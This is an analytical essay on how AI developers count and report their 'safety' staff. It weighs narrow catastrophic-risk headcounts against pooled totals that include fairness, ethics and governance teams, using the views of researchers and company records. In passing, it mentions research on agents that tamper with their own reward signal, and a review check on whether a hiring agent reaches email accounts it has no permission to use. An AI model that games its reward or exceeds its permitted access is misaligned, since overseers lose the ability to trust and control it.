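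The usual reply is that a category can be useful even if some cases are hard to classify. If 15 of the imaginary company's staff are hard to classify, it can report that between 60 and 75 people work on catastrophic risk and list the doubtful cases. Both numbers are far below 300. This reply works well for fairness and ethics staff, because most of them do work that is clearly not alignment research, such as auditing credit models.

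This answer is weaker for product safety. Someone who trains a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents may spend the next day training it to refuse requests for insults. If OpenAI's safety staff could be counted as 25 or 200, the doubtful cases may outnumber the clear ones, and a range that wide is of little use to the reader. A stricter rule would count only hours spent on specified risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control. Companies would have to keep time records, and staff would have to judge which risk each task addressed.

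### People harmed now

The other main objection is that a narrow count ignores people harmed by unfair AI systems. A developer could employ 200 alignment researchers and nobody to check whether its hiring tool rejects qualified Black applicants. A narrow count would rank it above a rival with 100 alignment researchers and a good fairness team. If newspapers and legislators then called the first company "safer", applicants rejected by its tool could fairly object that it was not safer for them.

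*Whose Safety?* (2026) examines a similar question in research. It covers 69,290 papers from ten major venues between 2020 and 2025. Among other things, it checks whether their abstracts mention harm to people or name Black communities, and whether they describe that harm in the language of safety or of ethics. It starts from the premise that developers' safety frameworks set the meaning of "safety" in policy and that published research usually puts that meaning into practice. If so, a counting rule could change the work as well as describe it, because a company that gets credit only for catastrophic-risk staff has a reason to hire more of them and fewer of everyone else.

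Supporters of the narrow count can cite Albergotti's comparison with workplace regulation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, while another agency handles discrimination in hiring, and few people take that to mean discrimination is unimportant. Albergotti thinks AI should have a similar division of labour, partly because he expects political fights over bias to damage work on weapons if both carry the same label.

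The comparison works only because the other agency exists. An AI developer that reports its catastrophic-risk staff has no obligation to report anyone else, and may not publish how many people work on discrimination. Supporters can argue that lawsuits and bad press already push companies to deal with present harms, while nobody could sue after human extinction. That pressure is real, but it depends on people finding out that an AI system treated them unfairly and being able to do something about it, and a rejected job applicant, for example, usually can't see how the software scored anyone else.

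Much of the objection goes away if the company follows Aguirre's advice and calls the figure "staff working on catastrophic risks" rather than "safety staff". Readers could mistake a count of "safety staff" for a measure of how the company treats job applicants, but they would have no reason to read the narrower label that way.

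## The case made by AI ethics researchers against being counted as AI safety

Many AI ethics researchers would be content with that narrower label because it leaves them out. Those who refuse to be counted as safety staff dislike the priorities associated with the word "safety", and many think their subject is what companies do rather than how models behave. Some also suspect that a company would use a pooled figure to take credit for ethics work while cutting it. Their position can look self-defeating, because US senators and European regulators ask companies about safety, and an ethics team included in the safety total could get some of that attention.

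### The priorities behind the word

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that compares language models to parrots because they string together words from a huge stock of text without understanding the context. The paper's listed authors, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), criticised the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

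Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, objected to who was setting the agenda. She said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter asserted priorities that benefit the institute's supporters, and that ignoring harms already happening is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Their objection also applies to headcounts, though the four weren't discussing those. Once human extinction is on a list of risks, everything else on the list looks small. A fairness researcher in the safety total would count as a minor contributor to preventing catastrophe, and might be the first laid off when a manager had to make cuts.

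In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), Gebru and Torres go further and attack the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live far in the future. They trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. On this view, counting responsible-AI and fairness staff in a developer's safety total would help the people responsible for the harm.

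The history is the weaker part of their argument. An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, and someone who tests whether a model can break into a computer network needn't hold any view about the far future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist, and against reducing AI ethics to algorithmic fairness. The charge of speculation was also easier to make in 2023. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos system has found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so the risk of large-scale cyberattack, at least, is no longer speculative.

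Gebru and Torres's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the history, is that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety protocols for those. A bank can test a credit model on the one job it does, but the developer of an all-purpose system has no complete list of uses to test.

### An older meaning of safety

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers took the word "safety" from engineers and changed its meaning. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and the paper is about military AI. They write that safety, to an engineer, means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, and always concerns a particular use.

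It also depends on first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target of 0.1. Engineers can then require, for example, that a system fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They present the evidence that it meets the requirement in a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

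Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers still use the vocabulary of safety but have dropped its limits on acceptable risk. A developer may promise to show that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or saying what probability of one is acceptable. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and leave elected representatives and regulators to decide whether to accept it. AI developers now measure the risk and also decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West think this has let developers replace established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones, which the two researchers call "safety revisionism".

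An alignment researcher could answer that nobody has failure rates for systems that don't exist yet. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably take that as a reason to keep such systems away from weapons and power stations.

A safety total based on Khlaaf and Myers West's definition would be very different from both of the imaginary company's figures, 60 and 300. It would include an engineer who makes an industrial control system fall back to manual operation. It might exclude someone who tests a general-purpose model for hacking ability, because the test isn't tied to a particular use. It might also exclude many fairness researchers, because the definition centres on lives, the environment and critical assets. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore give ethics researchers little reason to be counted in the total, but they still want to recover the word "safety".

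### Companies' aims and models' behaviour

Alignment researchers try to make a system do what its developer intends, but many ethics researchers worry about those intentions. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which attributes the harms of AI to the acts of "people and corporations deploying automated systems". The statement's priorities for regulation are transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, none of which a developer can achieve just by adjusting a model.

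If a police force uses facial recognition to follow protesters, a fairness researcher could make the system equally accurate for every ethnic group, and the police would then be able to follow all of them equally well. An ethics researcher might say that the company shouldn't have sold it. Labour raises a similar problem, because no test of the finished model would reveal how the data annotators who labelled its training and test examples were treated. Early studies of annotators found poor working conditions and little recognition, especially in poorer countries.

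This argument fits independent researchers better than the staff companies count. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) compared the abstracts of 391 responsible-AI papers written entirely by company researchers with those of 10,408 written entirely by academics. The company papers concentrated on technical subjects such as explainability and algorithmic fairness, while the academics wrote more about human rights, moral questions and effects on society. A corporate fairness engineer who corrects a credit model works on model behaviour, much as a safety engineer does.

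Critics can reply that companies narrowed the work by choosing what to encourage. *Model Cards*, a paper by Mitchell, Gebru and others, proposed short documents that describe a model as a nutrition label describes food. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) notes that Google promoted this idea in a prominent blog post, but that there appears to be no similar post for "Stochastic Parrots", which criticised the kind of technology Google was building.

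### Dismissals, closures and the published totals

Google's response to "Stochastic Parrots" is also the best-known evidence for the suspicion about pooled figures. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that executives demanded Gebru retract the paper or remove its Google authors. In December 2020 she said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google locked Mitchell out of its network the next month and later dismissed her. In February 2021 it put their team and other fairness teams under Marian Croak. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Croak asked in the video announcing her appointment.

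Three months later, and within half a year of Gebru's departure, Croak announced the plan to double her group to 200 people. A year after that, Google declined to tell reporters how many people it had added, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*. Croak said the teams were still growing. Alex Hanna, who had recently left the ethical-AI team, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna was not a neutral source, since she had joined Gebru's institute, but Google could have responded to her claim by giving a headcount.

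Google's reorganisation complicates any comparison of headcounts, because the company had combined five or six teams into one division and moved the accessibility team elsewhere. A group can double in size by absorbing other teams, so even an accurate count of 200 wouldn't have shown how many people Google had hired.

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023. Its two published responsible-AI headcounts both came after the closure, so they can't show whether the closure reduced the number of staff. The headcounts show growth, which may have been real, but they don't show whether the new staff did the work the closed team had done.

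Meta broke up its responsible-AI team in the same year, but it doesn't seem to have published a headline figure that this could have affected.

In March 2024 Albergotti cited a Google spokesman's statement to Wired that the company had moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation team into Trust and Safety. Google's regular responsible-AI reports give no headcount, so again no published number changed. A pooled total would have stayed almost the same whether those staff kept reviewing new products for ethical problems or switched to dealing with abuse of existing ones.

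These events only partly support the suspicion. Google and Microsoft both announced large or growing numbers of responsible-AI staff soon after losing prominent ethics staff, but no company has published a breakdown that would show ethics staff shrinking inside a stable total. Neither Google nor Microsoft had presented its figure as a count of alignment researchers. Keeping ethics staff out of the "safety" total wouldn't have exposed any of these changes, because a responsible-AI total can hide them too.

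### How much responsible-AI research companies publish

A company can't increase its published research just by moving people between departments, so papers are a useful check on headcounts. Ahmed and colleagues began with 1,771 companies that held at least one US patent in AI. They compared the almost 680,000 peer-reviewed papers these companies published between 2010 and 2022 with about 5.3 million from 100 leading universities.

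To find the responsible-AI papers, they trained a classifier on papers from three ethics conferences and papers on other subjects. It weighted a paper's abstract at 70% and its title and place of publication together at 30%. When they checked 500 of its decisions by hand, 92.4% were right. Responsible-AI papers are rare, so many of them could still be misclassified at that accuracy, but a keyword search and a large language model produced the same overall pattern.

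Ahmed and colleagues found that 34.5% of the 519 companies that had published any AI research had published at least one paper on responsible AI. They also looked at conferences and patents.

| Measure | Responsible AI | Conventional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies presenting at each leading conference, 2018–22 | 33, 28 and 6 at three conferences | More than 250 at each of ten |
| Conference papers with a company co-author | Roughly 20–23% throughout 2018–22 | 29% in 2018, 37% in 2022 |
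| Company papers cited in US patents | 88 | 7,532 |
| University papers cited in US patents | 396 | 15,236 |

The second row is the most informative because it doesn't depend on the size of the conferences. Companies were becoming more involved in mainstream AI research while their involvement in responsible-AI research stayed about the same. The patent counts are harder to interpret because there were far fewer responsible-AI papers to cite, and a company that drops a harmful feature has nothing to patent. IBM's free toolkit of more than 70 fairness measures, for example, may have changed products without affecting the patent counts.

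The averages also hide large differences between companies. IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible-AI research at rates comparable to elite universities, and half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three ethics conferences had a company author. Google contributed to ten of them, making it one of the field's strongest corporate publishers in the same period that it lost Gebru and Mitchell. The data end in 2022, before Microsoft and Meta closed or broke up their teams.

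Ahmed and colleagues also group some safety work with responsible AI. Their examples of good responsible-AI research from industry include Anthropic's method for training models on written principles and Google DeepMind's work on severe risks, which many people would call catastrophic-risk safety. This probably had little effect on their numbers, because they trained their classifier on papers from ethics conferences and left out preprints, where much of the newest safety research appears.

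Later evidence on generative AI suggests that corporate and academic research differ less from each other than both do from how people use the technology. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones addressed high-risk areas of deployment. Only six corporate papers and sixteen academic ones dealt with behavioural topics, and none of these covered addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

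### What ethics staff can change

An ethics team can be large and still have little say over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible-AI division whom the company had just put on paid leave, told Tech Brew in 2022 that other divisions didn't have to get ethics reviews from his division. He said the researchers had to persuade a product team that ethics would improve the product, and if they failed, the team could carry on without them. YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews, but Lemoine thought they were exceptions. If he was right, Croak's 200 researchers might have had less effect on products than 20 reviewers who could stop a launch.

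The broader evidence is similar, though it shows some improvement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies based on interviews, surveys and other work with people in industry. In studies from 2019 to 2022, staff often tested for unfairness only after a public incident, or because one employee cared about it. One study found managers telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. From 2023, more companies had specialist roles and established tests, and some staff began checking for bias during project planning.

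Money and authority for responsible-AI work have not kept up, and more than 120 of the studies found that companies gave it a lower priority than other AI development. Staff said their teams were severely understaffed and had time only for superficial checks. Some of their colleagues avoided the field because other work had more resources. Design, user-research and policy jobs were especially insecure. Support was even weaker at start-ups, which put survival first.

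Deng and colleagues also see a risk of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions. They compare this to research findings on the personnel departments that US employers built up in response to discrimination law. Courts came to accept the departments' procedures as evidence of good faith even where treatment of workers hadn't changed. A published headcount could reassure people in the same way. This is a better reason to distrust a pooled total than any of the closures, because it applies even when nobody loses a job.

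Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own workplaces. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. Underfunded staff have a reason to complain about money, but so many are unlikely to have invented the same complaint. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which if anything makes its bleak findings about industry more persuasive. The more serious limitation is that few of the studies looked at generative AI. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety totals attract the most interest.

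### What leaving the total might cost

Supporters of pooling can reply that teams with little influence need a label that carries weight. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) examined four AI developers and found that all four mentioned safety often in their technical documents but gave less attention to subjects such as accountability and explainability. If outsiders watch only the safety total, they won't notice when a company closes an ethics team that isn't counted in it.

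A law with a narrow definition could make this worse. If it required the imaginary company to hire 90 more catastrophic-risk specialists, the company might pay for them by cutting some of the 240 people the definition excluded. Under a pooled definition, it would have no such reason to cut them.

The "safety" label has a poor record of protecting anyone. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on safety in the narrowest sense and had a public promise of computing power, but it lasted less than a year. Most of Google's Responsible Innovation staff kept their jobs when they moved to a department with "safety" in its name. That is some evidence that the label helps, though their old work may not have continued after the move.

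Legal duties seem to be a better way to win support for ethics work. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank responsible-AI concerns, and privacy came first in all of them, probably because privacy law already applied to their employers. Practitioners also used the prospect of new rules to get funding for their work. An ethics team might therefore gain more from a law that requires discrimination testing than from being counted in the safety total, although a team under threat this year can't wait for legislators to pass one.

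Ethics researchers disagree about whether the safety label is worth accepting. Alondra Nelson regards rights and justice as part of safety, and Deng and colleagues searched for studies of "safety" and "red teaming" alongside "fairness" without treating them as rival fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want ethics and safety researchers to work on shared problems while being open about their differences, but they also warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own work. It is less clear how fairness engineers and ethics reviewers inside companies would like to be counted, since the best-known objections come from people who have left those companies or never worked for them.

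## The case for one combined total

Alondra Nelson thinks the word "safety" was already broad and that the people who want a narrow count are changing it, whereas Yudkowsky objects to people broadening it. Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and that the trust-and-safety teams that deal with abuse on technology platforms built on their work. Both groups had many kinds of harm in mind. She dates the narrowing to autumn 2023, when the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to work on technical problems in future advanced systems. If she is right, a company that publishes one total for everyone who works against AI harms is following the older usage, and a company that leaves out its fairness researchers should justify the omission.

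### Who changed the meaning

Nelson's evidence comes partly from government. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which she led, begins with the principle "Safe and Effective Systems". In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets safety in the Blueprint as including discrimination and bias. On 1 November 2023, during Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Chen (2023) reports in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that she included threats to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity as a whole. Nelson told Albergotti that the American approach also covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

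This shows what one administration, in which Nelson had served, meant by "safety". The next administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI in early 2025, so stated US policy no longer supports her argument. Britain has also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The history of the phrase "AI safety" also supports Nelson's case less than the history of the work does. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade a small group who worried about catastrophe used the phrase, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as belonging to different fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favour the broad meaning, but their *What Is AI Safety?* concedes that researchers have treated algorithmic bias as marginal to AI safety, if they included it at all. Nelson can answer that the work is older than the phrase. A reading list from the research institute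 Data & Society, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, points out that safety engineers have long studied machines together with the people and organisations around them. Both histories are probably true, and neither obliges a company to combine the totals or keep them separate.

Nelson has a better argument than the one about who used the word first. In July 2023 she and the philosopher Seth Lazar published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says the article opposes a narrow technical approach and supports a "sociotechnical" one, which treats an AI system as part of a larger social system. For example, if a hospital buys a model that decides which patients to see first, a technical test can show how often the model is wrong, but a sociotechnical researcher would also want to know whether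 a nurse on the night shift can overrule it. Nelson and Lazar argue that unchecked digital technology serves power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that "making advanced AI safe" includes reducing those risks too.

On this view, a company that counts only its alignment researchers leaves out people whose findings it needs in order to know whether its product is safe. Lazar also helped to organise a November 2023 meeting, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), that brought together AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. But the argument concerns what safety includes, so a company could accept all of it and still publish two totals instead of one.

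### Whether it is all one field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini come closer to supporting a single total. They define AI safety as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They say any definition should explain why recognised safety research belongs together, and that using it should lead to less harm.

Supporters of a combined total point out that most technical safety research is done on models that already exist. Interpretability and training on human preferences have no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. A definition of safety based on catastrophe therefore splits a single body of work.

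Their second argument matters more for headcounts. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a current chatbot, and under a narrow definition only the team that presented its result as a lesson about future systems would be doing safety research. A company could then raise its narrow total by rewriting job descriptions. A pooled total wouldn't move, because it already includes both teams. (The company could still try the same trick at the outer edge, by describing ordinary quality testing as harm prevention.)

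Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. If the imaginary company took this advice, it would have trouble reporting 60 and 240 separately, because it would have no team boundaries to count by.

Critics may worry that work on catastrophic risk would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first whenever it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it often wouldn't, so their reply is unlikely to reassure anyone who wants a narrow count. They also assume that somebody ranks projects by the harm they prevent. A company also considers cost and sales value, so it might prefer a fairness audit for reasons that Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reject.

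### What safety researchers publish

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic papers on 1 November 2023 for work on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". After some further filtering and removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following citations from eleven influential papers. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, that gave no safety motive, or that applied only to one very particular use, which left 383.

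They sorted these into eight types by the risk addressed. The most common was "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as an image classifier making errors because some of its training pictures were mislabelled. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which includes the papers on superintelligence and work on agents that tamper with their own reward signal.

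Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety closely resembles older safety work in aviation and medicine. They worry that presenting it as a project to prevent extinction drives away people who would otherwise contribute, and makes those who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures generally. They don't want less research on existential risk.

Their evidence supports only half of the case for pooling. The search had no term for fairness, bias or ethics, and none of the eight types is discrimination. An audit of one bank's credit model might well have been excluded as too specific. "Robust" is also a common word in statistics, which must have helped make noise and outliers the most common type, and the review left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The review therefore shows that a great deal of safety research has nothing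 to do with catastrophe, but not that fairness researchers do safety research. It most clearly supports adding engineers who make classifiers cope with bad data to the imaginary company's total, and they are in neither the 60 nor the 240.

### A third of the research budget

Even some of the researchers most worried about extreme risk have asked for a single spending target that covers both safety and ethics. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". Shortening this to "a third for safety" leaves out ethical use.

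The list has nine areas. Five are meant to make AI reliably safe:

- overseeing AI systems and keeping them honest
- making them behave predictably in new situations
- understanding how they reach decisions
- "inclusive AI development"
- failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory

The other four would help governments and companies manage the risks: tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment, assessment of risk in its social setting, and defences against misuse. Fairness is part of inclusive development, which covers methods for reducing bias and for considering the values of the many populations that AI will affect.

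A fairness researcher who invents a better way to correct a credit model would therefore count. An ethics reviewer who reads launch plans is a harder case, because that work is not research and may not be in the research budget. Whether the reviewer counts depends on whether "ethical use" adds something to the list or only states its purpose, and the sentence can be read either way. Under both readings, the target is much narrower than Microsoft's 400, which included salespeople.

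The base is clearer than in OpenAI's pledge of computing power, but Bengio and colleagues describe one-third for safety as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. That fits a budget split evenly between safety, capabilities and something else, such as product development. If all the rest goes to capabilities, they get twice as much as safety.

A company like the imaginary one would still miss the target after pooling. If its research spending is proportional to its staff numbers, it would need to count 500 of its 1,500 AI researchers and engineers to reach a third. A narrow count leaves it 440 short, and counting all 300 still leaves it 200 short. Under the target's wording, the company could hire only bias specialists to fill those 200 places, but computing costs would make that harder. Much of an advanced developer's research money goes on processors, and fairness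 work uses so few of them that the company would probably have to fund many alignment experiments to reach a third.

Bengio and colleagues worry about losing control of AI, but they support a target that also covers present harms because they say the choice is not "either/or". They point out that discrimination and misinformation are already happening, and argue that present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions. There may also have been a tactical reason, though the paper doesn't mention one. It calls itself a consensus paper, and its 25 authors include legal scholars, a historian and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It also appeals to public funders, who have to care about discrimination whatever they think of superintelligence. The paper cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, and it is easier to agree that so small a total should grow than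 to agree on how to divide it.

They did want researchers to address the whole list "with an eye toward powerful future systems", though. A company that spent its third on today's credit models would meet the target but ignore that request.

### Safety inside responsible AI

Nelson treats fairness as part of safety, while Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index treats safety as part of responsible AI. The Index arranges the dimensions of responsible AI in three layers. The first covers what a system should achieve, including fairness. The second covers ways of controlling risk, including safety, security and robustness. The third covers accountability and human oversight. The Index defines safety broadly enough to include risks to mental well-being, political systems and human rights, so a researcher who studies election manipulation could fit under several headings.

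Stanford HAI also combined security and safety with fairness, privacy and transparency when it counted 1,521 responsible-AI papers at six leading conferences in 2025. It published a figure for each topic as well, which Microsoft did not do for its staff. A company could reasonably cite this count as a precedent for reporting one "responsible AI" total. The count is a weaker precedent for calling that total "safety", the name many ethics researchers object to.

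Microsoft uses the same arrangement in its working rules. Its rewritten Responsible AI Standard has core requirements for every model, platform service and application, plus "scenario requirements" for special cases. One special case is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and another is "sensitive interactions", meaning chatbots that people might become emotionally attached to. The Standard therefore treats rules against catastrophic misuse and rules against a chatbot acting too human as the same kind of requirement. Microsoft keeps its Frontier Governance Framework as a separate policy, but says that teams who follow the Standard will arrive at the same expectations.

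### The same reviewers and the same tools

The practical case for pooling starts with how such a rulebook works. Suppose a team is building an agent that ranks job applicants and emails the best ones. Under a process like Microsoft's, the team first records what the system is and which special cases apply. It then tests the agent, adds safeguards and submits the results for review before release. After release, incident staff handle whatever goes wrong.

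One reviewer might check whether the agent ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and then whether it can get into email accounts it has no permission to use. The first check is fairness work, while the second concerns loss of control, a risk that Microsoft says agents can increase. Nobody records how much time the reviewer spends on each.

The same applies to tools. If ten engineers at the imaginary company maintain a platform that runs both bias tests and hacking tests, anyone making a narrow count has to include all ten, leave them all out, or guess at a fraction. A pooled total includes all ten. Supporters can fairly say that splitting such people would make the number more precise but no more accurate.

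Even if fairness and extreme-risk work share a review process, a combined total doesn't show how many people work on extreme risks. Microsoft's frontier-model requirements presumably applied to very few of the products and features it reviewed, but Microsoft doesn't say how many. A reviewer who spends 1% of their time on extreme risks adds as much to a headcount as a full-time alignment researcher.

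Sharing tools doesn't guarantee that work on one goal helps the others, either. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 experiment in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four collections of faces, using methods meant to improve fairness, privacy, explainability or robustness. No method improved all four qualities. Training for fairness worked only on the most unbalanced collection, and it made the classifiers less robust on every collection. The result may not apply to large language models, because the classifiers were small and did only one task, but it shows that two people counted in the same total can undermine each other's work.

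### What the sum measures

A combined headcount is easy to calculate, but readers who treat it as a measure of protection need to know how much an hour of one kind of work is worth in hours of the other. Suppose a second company has 200 people on catastrophic risk and 100 on responsible AI and ethics, which gives it the same total as the first company, 300. The table shows how the totals change if readers give one kind of work ten times the weight of the other.

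| Weight given to each person | First company (60 + 240) | Second company (200 + 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 300 | 300 |
| Catastrophic-risk staff count ten times | 840 | 2,100 |
| Responsible-AI and ethics staff count ten times | 2,460 | 1,200 |

The factor of ten is arbitrary, but people who disagree about the chance of extinction could easily differ by more than that. Equal weighting is also a choice, though a less obvious one. Test designers face the same difficulty. HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks that Stanford HAI reports, averages a test of social bias with tests on self-harm, harassment and other dangers, so a model can become more biased and keep its score by improving on the other tests.

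Defenders of pooling can reasonably answer that every safety total combines different kinds of work. Even the narrow total adds people who work on biological weapons to people who work on loss of control, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. A school can say how many teachers it has without claiming that an hour of music is worth an hour of maths. On this account, 300 measures effort, not protection. That defence works for readers who take the number that way. But the senators and journalists who ask for safety totals mostly want to know whether a company is doing enough about a particular danger, so the weight given to each kind of work matters to them.

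Even those readers can learn something from a pooled total when it is small. If a developer with 6,000 employees had only 20 people working on all kinds of AI harm, at most 20 could be working on either loss of control or discrimination, and both camps could complain without agreeing on how to weight the two. With a total of 300, that upper limit would be too high to be much use.

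## The case for reporting the two separately

The main argument for separate reporting is that readers can calculate a combined total from separate figures for catastrophic-risk staff and for responsible-AI and ethics staff, but they can't work out the separate figures from the total alone. This holds whoever is right about the meaning of "safety" or the chance of extinction. Readers who want a narrow count can use the catastrophic-risk figure, those who favor pooling can add the two, and those who think one kind of work matters more can give it more weight.

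Separate lines also follow Aguirre's advice to be precise about the concern, and they answer much of the ethics researchers' objection, as long as the company doesn't put both lines under the heading "AI safety". Staff who do both kinds of work are harder to report this way.

### One developer, three shares

An invented developer, somewhat larger than the imaginary company in the earlier examples, has 2,000 AI staff. They include the following people.

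| Staff | People | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 60 | 60 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 40 | 40 |
| Fairness | 50 | 50 |
| Ethics review | 30 | 30 |
| Governance | 40 | 40 |
| Societal impact | 20 | 20 |
| Champions, at 10% of their time | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 340 | 250 |

The societal-impact researchers study how people use the company's models and what that does to work, politics and private life.

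Alignment and evaluation add up to 100 people, so the catastrophic-risk share is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%. Pooling everyone in FTEs gives 250 ÷ 2,000, or 12.5%. Pooling by headcount gives 340 ÷ 2,000, or 17%. The company could publish any of the three without telling a lie, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. (None comes near the one-third that Bengio and colleagues wanted, though their target was for research budgets.)

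Under separate reporting, the company would publish 100 FTEs on catastrophic risk, or 5%, and 150 FTEs on responsible AI and ethics, or 7.5%. It would add that champions' time accounts for 10 of the 150. Without that note, readers would have the same problem as with Microsoft's part-time staff, whose hours nobody outside the company knows.

### What the sum hides

Suppose that over the next year alignment loses 20 people and governance gains 40, or that fairness falls from 50 people to 20 while evaluation grows from 40 to 90.

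| | Catastrophic-risk FTEs | Responsible-AI and ethics FTEs | Pooled FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Alignment −20, governance +40 | 80 | 190 | 270 |
| Fairness −30, evaluation +50 | 150 | 120 | 270 |

The company could announce in either case that its safety staff had grown by 8%. If governance grows while alignment shrinks, the company loses a fifth of its catastrophic-risk staff and a third of its alignment researchers. If evaluation grows while fairness shrinks, it loses three-fifths of its fairness team. Different people would be upset by each change, but if they saw only the pooled figure, they would have no reason to ask about it.

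There may be a good explanation, such as a new law that requires more governance officers or a model that needs much more testing because it can break into networks. Reporting the two separately only lets outsiders see that an explanation is needed.

Two separate figures can still hide shifts between teams within each half. If the fairness team shrinks from 50 to 20 while governance grows from 40 to 70, the published figures stay at 100 and 150. An ethics researcher who suspects that companies are replacing scrutiny with paperwork would want to see this change, but the two figures wouldn't show it. Nor would they show a company moving 30 people from making models behave well to measuring what they can do. The argument for splitting the total therefore also supports splitting each half, and the natural place to stop is the list of teams in the first table. A company may not want to go that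 far, because two resignations from a team of 20 would show up as a 10% fall and rivals could see where it is hiring.

### Where to put people who do both

Anthropic's societal-impacts researchers are a good test of any rule for separating fairness staff from safety staff. In December 2023 Anthropic published a study of whether its model Claude 2 discriminated by age, gender or race across 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to grant a loan. In April 2024 four of the same people published a study of how far arguments written by Claude models changed readers' minds on policy questions. The discrimination study is clearly fairness work. The persuasion study could count as fairness or safety work, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out.

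Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council also deals with both fairness and severe risks. It reviews projects against Google's AI principles, which include avoiding unfair bias. The company's 2025 framework for severe risks also lists the council among the bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning threshold, for example in its ability to help with cyberattacks. An employee who prepares papers for the council could therefore work on both bias and cyberattacks.

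The simplest rule is to go by team name. The Future of Life Institute used a version of it in its survey. In reply, Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, its frontier red team (which probes what its models can do) and safeguards, "and more". Someone adding up the named teams would leave out the societal-impacts researchers, though they may be part of the "more". "Responsibility and Safety" is just as hard to place, since the name fits both columns. Companies can also reorganise. If Anthropic put its societal-impacts researchers in one department with the red team, a count by department could reclassify the discrimination study as catastrophic-risk work.

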